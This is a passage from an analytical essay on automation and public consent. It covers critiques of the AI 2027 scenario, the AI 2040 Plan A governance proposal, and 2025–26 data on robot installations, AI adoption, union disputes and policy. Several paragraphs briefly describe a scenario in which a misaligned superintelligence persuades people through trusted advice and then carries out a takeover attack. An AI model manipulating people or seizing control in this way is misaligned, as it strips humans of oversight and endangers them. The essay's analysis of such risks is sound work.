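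"The government sets up robot zones after the AI warns it about Chinese drones" is easier to picture but less probable than "the government sets up robot zones". Marcus complains that *AI 2027* gives no probabilities for its steps, which include particular political choices and the conversion of car factories. He supposes that there are eight independent steps, each with a 5 per cent chance, which he calls generous. The chance of all eight happening is then about 4 in 100 billion.

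That result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent, for which he offers no calculation. With an 80 per cent chance for each of the eight steps, the answer would be 17 per cent. He also assumes that the steps are independent, and says that he does so for simplicity. This assumption matters a great deal for the six consents. If each has an 80 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all six is

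0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or about 26 per cent.

Now suppose that all six consents depend on the arms race, which has an 80 per cent chance of becoming intense enough to frighten both countries. Every group consents if it does, and none consents otherwise. Each consent still has an 80 per cent chance, but the chance of getting all six is now 80 per cent too.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Firms, for instance, would buy cheap AI in a peaceful world too. Suppose that each group has a 95 per cent chance of consenting in an arms race and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. Each consent is still 80 per cent likely overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the chance of all six is

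0.8 × 0.95⁶ + 0.2 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.59.

One consent can also make another less likely, since voters may become angrier if firms replace their staff quickly. If firms have an 80 per cent chance of automating fast, and voters accept fast automation three times in four and slow automation every time, then each consent again has an 80 per cent chance on its own. But the two happen together only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent if they were independent. Anyone who defends the story by citing the arms race has to weigh it against this kind of backlash.

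Kokotajlo and his co-authors had already granted part of Marcus's point by calling their story one of many possible futures, and they invite readers to write alternatives that branch off where the readers think it goes wrong. This is a fair reply if the question is whether a robot economy gets built at all, because a refusal can block one path and leave others open. If American voters closed the zones, investors could go elsewhere. If three other countries each had an independent 50 per cent chance of letting them in, the chance that at least one would is 87.5 per cent. A refusal may also last only until the next election.

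But the reply doesn't make the published path any more likely, and other paths could lead to different endings. People would find it easier to stay suspicious of factories that moved abroad after a public revolt than of factories that everyone had welcomed. The authors could defend their general expectation by pointing to the many possible paths, but they would then have to show that most of those paths end in takeover.

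Marcus also worries that the story could be self-fulfilling. He says that by dwelling on conflict with China, such scenarios feed the fears of hawks in both countries and help AI companies raise money. If the six consents all depend on fear of China, anything that increases that fear makes all of them more likely. He adds that *AI 2027* never considers working with China, which isn't quite right. The story includes China's offer of a pause and the later treaty, though neither leads to real cooperation.

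### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments make a real deal. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction, and has governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040 Plan A Thread*, a forum discussion, lists six authors: Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean, who had worked on *AI 2027*, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt.

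Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040* but isn't a named author, explains its deal between the United States and China in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s the American government decides that it can't control AI while racing China, and proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Neither side trusts the other, so they trace AI chips through factories and sales records and move them into data centres that both can inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

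The two countries then raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs roughly as capable as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of them to work on alignment and most other problems.

The governments also limit how fast the economy can grow. Alexander explains that if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America would become nine times bigger relative to China within ten years and could easily crush it. So the governments confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's July interview with 80,000 Hours, write that countries cap their growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power and trading permits for it. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*, writes that governments also auction permits for robots.

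One doubling a year is a very loose limit. The robot economy in *AI 2027* starts by doubling about every 7.6 months, so the cap would make it only about 1.6 times slower. Binder estimated that an automated economy using 2017 methods would double every one to two years, so it might never reach the cap. The cap would mainly restrain growth from new technology. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which average wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with "severe limits on AI progress and robot production". That is between seven and eight doublings in ten years.

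Most paid work disappears anyway. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The rest live on a "citizens' dividend", a regular payment to everyone from the proceeds of automation. Alexander says it starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a collapse in prices. The dividend thus rises 64-fold in two years, while the capped economy could grow only fourfold, so much of the increase must come from a larger share of the economy going to the dividend or from the price adjustment.

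### Consent without an arms race

In *AI 2040*, a treaty ends the arms race but most of the automation continues, which suggests that the arms race isn't the only reason people consent to it. Firms still replace their workers because AI is cheaper, and people accept this because they get a share of the money. *AI 2040* evidently assumes that these ordinary motives are enough, provided that governments handle them well.

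The two scenarios differ most in the role of voters. In *AI 2027* they object, and the government works around them. In *AI 2040* AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the next government adopts a plan to deal with it. Buteau considers the dividend essential, because the plan would fail politically if the public bore the disruption while a few companies kept the profits. Paying people a fixed share under law is more secure than buying off protesters. But people would still depend on a government that no longer needed their labour, which is the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

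In *AI 2040*, communities also keep more control over their land, because growth has to stay in the monitored zones. Alexander points out that nobody would find a 200-storey factory in their backyard. Humans control military decisions for longer than in *AI 2027*, where generals hand over control before anyone has established that the AI is trustworthy. Around 2040, once researchers are very certain they have made AIs trustworthy, governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy.

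AI advice is as important in *AI 2040* as in *AI 2027*. Alexander admits that readers may wonder where the political will for all these good decisions comes from. *AI 2040* answers that voters, politicians and journalists would consult a range of AI forecasters and advisers, which could convincingly explain which policies would go well. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 also wins people over with excellent advice, so the advisers in *AI 2040* are safer only if people have good grounds to trust them. Kokotajlo expects competition and openness to provide those grounds. Several companies would sell similar AIs, and regulations would force each company to publish how it made its AIs, which he compares to ingredient labels on food.

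The plan also calls for building a robot economy before superintelligence exists. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, the opposite of what they are doing now. This would give people years to get used to weaker AIs and learn how to control them. But if a superintelligence turned out to be misaligned in 2040, the mines, factories and robots would already exist, so it would not need to cooperate for years while people built them. The plan lets governments prolong the pause until alignment is solved, but Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent if they adopt it.

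One of the plan's principles is that people should be able to reverse what they have done. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, so nobody could use them to race ahead. But by 2036, AI would do most of the country's work. Destroying the data centres would stop many of the factories and shrink the income that pays the dividend, so a government might hesitate even when it had good reason to act.

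### Whether governments would agree

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects the objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Some critics doubt that China would sign an agreement that left it permanently behind, or that America would sign one that let China catch up. Mowshowitz replies that many treaties looked impossible until shortly before governments signed them. He adds that during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed businesses and handed out trillions in cash, which few people would have thought possible a few months earlier. The comparison makes the dividend look more plausible, but those payments were temporary, and most people expected to go back to work.

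Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than in the scenario. Mowshowitz agrees with another commentator that this wouldn't much affect the recommendations. It could affect consent, however, because if AI took over office work quickly but robots took much longer to build, many people would lose their wages before the economy had grown enough to pay them a large dividend.

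Fifteen months after *AI 2027*, most of its authors had worked out a detailed plan for how governments could limit automation, but they thought it probably wouldn't happen. Rodriguez and Cox give their estimate as 5 to 20 per cent for this plan or something like it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post who defends the plan's calculations puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 per cent. If the first estimate covers only reaching a deal, the chance of reaching one that also lasts is between 2.5 and 10 per cent.

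## 2025 and 2026: what firms, workers, voters and governments have done about automation

In 2025 and 2026, real people made smaller versions of the decisions about automation that people make in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

Nobody has yet faced the choices in these scenarios. No government can offer its citizens $25,000 a year from robot profits, and none has a rival whose superintelligence is designing weapons. The decisions of 2025 and 2026 therefore show how people respond when both the gains and the threats are modest. Larger gains would probably make people more willing to automate, but faster job losses could make them less willing.

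### Robots in factories

Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024, as Popa reports in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026). Most of these robots are jointed arms that stand in one place and weld, paint or move parts. The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a non-profit body whose members include robot makers.

About 5 million robots now work in factories, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. In AI 2027, the robot economy at first doubles every 7.6 months, about eleven times as fast. If it grew ten times more slowly, which is close to the real rate, the story's attack would move to 2048. But the real rate is a poor guide to how fast the number of more capable robots would grow, since today's robots can do only a few jobs and managers buy them as they find uses for them.

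The table gives the 2025 figures for the largest markets, some of them from Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026).

| Market | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 603,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

Nearly all the growth was in China. Its factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, according to the IFR, and their yearly total rose by 59,000, while the world total rose by about 60,000. Outside China, gains in the United States and some other countries offset falls in Japan and in the European Union, where installations dropped by 11 per cent.

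Robot sales can fall even when firms don't object to robots. In China's food and drink industry, installations rose by 86 per cent in 2024 and fell by 37 per cent in 2025, probably because firms had bought what they needed for the time being.

Most firms could still use many more robots of the kinds already on sale. The IFR (2026) counts 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea, or about one for every nine employees. The world average is 152, or one for every 66. If the number of workers stayed the same and the stock of robots kept growing by 9 per cent a year, the world would take more than 22 years to reach the South Korean level. Presumably many firms hold back because local wages are low, or because they make too few of any one product to justify programming a robot for it. Firms' willingness to add robots depends on price, and these figures show little sign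 that they refuse robots that would pay for themselves.

Humanoids are still a very small share of new robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 were made in 2025, roughly one for every 38 industrial robots installed that year. Simpler machines are selling better. Sales of professional service robots, which do commercial work such as carrying goods around a warehouse, grew by 24 per cent to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. This fits Lee's expectation that companies will usually prefer a cheaper, more specialised machine to a humanoid.

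Robot makers don't expect a sudden change either. In *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics forecasts that the Chinese market will grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029. At those rates, yearly sales would take between seven and fourteen years to double. An industry body has reason to be optimistic about its own sales, so this is some evidence against an ordinary boom as large as the one in AI 2027. The forecast doesn't consider superintelligence, so it isn't evidence about what would happen after one arrived.

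### AI in offices

Firms have taken up AI software faster than robots because they can start using it with a subscription. The best measure for the United States is a survey that the Census Bureau sends to a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of firms said they used AI, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

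The rate in mid-2025 was about 9 per cent, but much of the apparent jump since then may come from a change in the survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the survey used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". Since November 2025 it has asked about "any of its business functions", so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements now clearly counts. Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. At the beginning of 2025 about 9 per cent planned to use it within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June.

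Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion (2026)*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. The 32 per cent includes all of a firm's staff, even if only its marketing department uses AI.

Surveys of firms that are keener on AI give much higher numbers. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, asked 2,473 people who had been through its training programme for small businesses, and 86 per cent said they used AI, up from 56 per cent in 2024. These owners are not typical, because they chose to take a business course from a bank, so their answers are more useful for showing what happened after firms adopted AI than how many did. Only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their main operations,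 according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Some 84 per cent reported no change in their workforce because of AI, while 6 per cent had cut staff and 5 per cent had added some.

In AI 2027, companies have nearly stopped hiring programmers by July 2027. Real firms in 2026 have made a much smaller change. They readily buy AI tools for their existing staff but are slow to reorganise around them. If AI could do a whole job at a tenth of the price, competition might force firms to reorganise quickly, but a firm that takes two years to change its accounting software might also be slow to replace its staff.

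### Refusing automation at the docks

Workers have more reason than their employers to refuse automation, and dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have done so most successfully. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024. It returned to work after the employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, then argued with them about automation for three months. The contract that members approved in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but allows ports to introduce some partly automated machinery, with job guarantees.

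The union therefore kept its ban on full automation and still got the pay rise, while the employers agreed to provide jobs in return for partial automation. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had sided with the dockworkers in December 2024, saying that the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it did to them.

The contract runs until the end of September 2030, a few months after the attack in AI 2027. If the story's dates were right and the union held to its terms, people would still be working these ports throughout the robot build-up. That would slow the ports down but wouldn't stop the build-up, because dockworkers protecting their own jobs from automation have no obvious reason to refuse to unload parts for robots that will replace other workers.

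Drivers have had less success. In California the Teamsters, a union representing many American lorry drivers, backed bills to require a trained person on board heavy driverless lorries. The state legislature passed one in 2023 and another in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The drivers needed the governor's signature, whereas the dockworkers could close the ports themselves.

### Hyundai and the humanoid robot

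The first large dispute over humanoids came in South Korea, which already has more robots per worker than any other country. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented a production version of Atlas, a humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would start using the robots in 2028. Its shares rose to record highs. The company's union warned members of "employment shocks" in an internal letter and said "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without its agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026).

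In June more than 86 per cent of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to allow a strike, according to The Korea Times (2026). Partial strikes began in mid-July and were the union's first against humanoids, according to *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026). On 21 August they grew into a full-day walkout, the union's first full-scale strike in ten years.

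The workers also wanted higher pay, bigger bonuses and a later retirement age, and they might well have gone on strike even if Atlas had not been an issue. The table compares some of their demands, drawn partly from Humanoid Guide's *Hyundai workers seek consent rights on Atlas deployment*, with the terms they accepted.

| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | The right to refuse them | Information about new technology, and further talks on jobs |
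| Employment | Protection against job losses | 500 new technical workers by 2028 |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more (about $108) | 100,000 won more (about $73) |
| Retirement | A later retirement age | A later age if the law changes |

None of the reported terms gives the union a veto over robots. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) reports that Hyundai promised to tell the union openly about progress on new technologies and to work with employees on the changes they bring. The 500 recruits equal a little over 1 per cent of the union's membership. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) quotes a statement after the vote in which Hyundai said both sides recognised that AI and robotics were essential to the future of the industry. The union had threatened in January to keep every such robot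 out, but by September it had accepted a wage deal and a promise of more talks, although it can still raise the matter before the robots arrive.

The union values the package, which includes cash bonuses and 15 Hyundai shares, at 40.84 million won (about $30,000) per member for the year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*. The displaced workers who build the robot factories in AI 2027 also receive shares, but Hyundai's workers received theirs while keeping their jobs. The union negotiates pay every year and would have won much of the $30,000 anyway, so the full amount should not be counted as payment for accepting Atlas.

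Many members were not satisfied with the deal. It passed with 61.5 per cent of the votes, but more than a fifth of members didn't vote, so only about 48 per cent of all members voted for it.

#### What the strike cost

The union stopped work for a combined 60 hours over the year. Because Hyundai builds cars in two shifts, production stopped for about 120 hours and the company made around 55,200 fewer vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). That report puts the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion), though another in the same newspaper that day said only that they exceeded 1 trillion won. The higher figure is more than the roughly 1.6 trillion won that the settlement was worth to all the union's members. Lost sales overstate Hyundai's loss, since only part of them would have been profit and some customers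 will have waited for their cars, but the workers could clearly do a great deal of damage in a few days.

They could do so because people still assemble the cars. A plant where robots did nine-tenths of the work might keep running through much of a strike, especially if managers could cover the remaining jobs for a week. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence while others need their labour, and that applies here on a small scale. The union has more power to refuse Atlas before the robots arrive than it would have afterwards, so it has good reason to fight early.

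The Korean union also can't close the plant in the American state of Georgia where Hyundai plans to use its Atlas robots first, from 2028. If the robots work well there, the company can compare that plant's costs with its Korean factory's at the next round of talks. A refusal in one country could therefore delay the robots there without delaying them much overall.

#### What firms could pay if the robots worked

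The sums in these disputes are small compared with what capable robots could earn. Binder's $30,000 robot, which replaces people paid $30 an hour, would work about 8,760 hours a year if it never stopped. That is about as much as four full-time workers, and the work would be worth roughly $263,000. An owner who gave each of those four people $30,000 a year would still keep about half the money, before paying for the robot and its upkeep.

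So firms in a robot boom could afford to offer much more than they do now, but the offer might still fail. Someone on $30 an hour earns about $62,000 in a full year, and $30,000 would replace less than half of that. The payment would also have to arrive every year, and people who had already left the factory couldn't reopen a contract or strike if the employer broke its word, as the dockworkers and the Hyundai union can.

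### Voters with other worries

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71 per cent said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But people readily express concern about a danger that a pollster has just mentioned, so whether they raise an issue themselves is a better test of whether it will affect their votes.

The polling firm Gallup asks people, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and they answer in their own words (Gallup, 2026). In the autumn 2026 figures in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 per cent named the advancement of computers and technology. Gallup has no separate category for AI. Some people worried about AI may have said "jobs" instead, but not many, since only 1 per cent named unemployment. Others could have named prices or the government, if they were thinking of their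 electricity bills or of politicians who are too close to technology companies.

In AI 2027, a leak about Agent-4 raises the share of Americans who name AI as the most important problem to 20 per cent by October 2027. The share in 2026 was 1 per cent, so it would have to rise twentyfold in about a year. Public opinion can move very fast after a shock. In 2020, Covid-19 went from almost unknown to the main public worry within a few months. The low 2026 figure therefore doesn't show that the scenario is wrong.

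Forecasters have become more doubtful that AI will concern the public as much as it does in the story. On the prediction site Metaculus, they estimate what percentage of Americans will name AI or the advancement of technology as the top issue in January 2028. Their estimate in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was 19.3 per cent in August 2025, close to the story's 20 per cent, but had fallen to 11.7 per cent by July 2026. One reason they gave is that even the largest issues get fairly low scores, such as 14 per cent for immigration and 9 per cent for inflation.

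If voters don't rank AI among the main problems, a government can pursue automation more easily than the one in AI 2027, which has to ignore an angry public. But voters who are unconcerned because they have hardly thought about automation haven't agreed to lose their jobs, and most of them have not yet been asked to give anything up.

People object more when the AI industry builds near them. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a public backlash against data centres is setting the administration against its own supporters. Platformer describes the administration's sales pitch for AI as little more than "get rich and beat China", and says it has failed to win over many people outside venture capital. This is a journalist's judgement, not a poll, but it suggests that fear of China persuades officials much more than it persuades people who live near a proposed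 data centre. These communities are already refusing data centres, or at least demanding more in return for them, long before anyone wants to build a robot factory in their town.

### Governments that push and governments that delay

China's government has backed automation more fully than any other. It began a national robotics strategy about ten years ago, and its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses and treats robots as a main source of economic growth, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Thousands of industrial and regional plans must now follow that aim, according to IFR's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of New Five-Year Plan*. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the country already has around 2 million factory robots, about two-fifths of the world's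 total.

China has reasons to automate that don't depend on an arms race. Its population is ageing, and the International Federation of Robotics expects a shortage of workers to sustain demand for robots. A local official who approves a robot factory may be trying to keep a town's industry alive after its young people have left. China would probably go on automating even if its relations with the United States became friendly, which supports the assumption in *AI 2040* that a treaty would leave most of the automation in place.

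The United States has no comparable plan for robots, though the industry's main trade association has asked for one. American factories install about a ninth as many robots as China's. The government has done more for data centres. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large ones and make federal land available. This order is the nearest American equivalent of the special economic zones in AI 2027, although it relaxes far fewer rules, and the land is for computers and their power supply. Trump has also refused to slow AI development, including in September 2026, when some AI industry leaders were asking for caution.

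Rivalry between countries can slow the spread of robots as well as speed it up. The IFR (2026) reports new restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, on advanced robots made abroad. Chinese brands sold 195,000 industrial robots in their home market in 2025, about a third of all those installed worldwide. An American firm that can't buy from the largest group of suppliers has to pay more or wait for other suppliers to expand.

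American states have set their own policies on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the administration wanted to limit such laws. Even senators who usually supported the president did not want to take this power from their states.

In August 2026 Texas, which is usually quick to welcome industry, paused approvals for data centres to connect to the electricity grid. Most of the state's grid lies outside federal regulation, so a president couldn't easily lift the pause. The pause only delays connections, and developers with enough money may generate their own power instead. It bears on the consent of communities as well as governments, because data centres share the grid with other customers.

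A delay of this kind would matter much more during a robot boom. At the present growth rate of 9 per cent a year, halting the whole robot industry for six months would leave it about 4 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. If the industry were doubling every 7.6 months, the same halt would leave it about 42 per cent smaller. Officials could therefore limit the industry's growth more with such a halt in 2028 than in 2026, but investors and generals would also have more reason to stop them from imposing it.

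In September 2026, California banned employers from letting an AI alone decide to fire someone, so a person must still spend time on the decision. How much this protects workers depends on whether the manager looks into each case or simply approves what the software recommends, as many office workers do in Laine's scenario. The law restricts the use of AI to manage workers more than its use to replace them, since a manager who has properly considered the decision can still dismiss a whole department and give its work to software.
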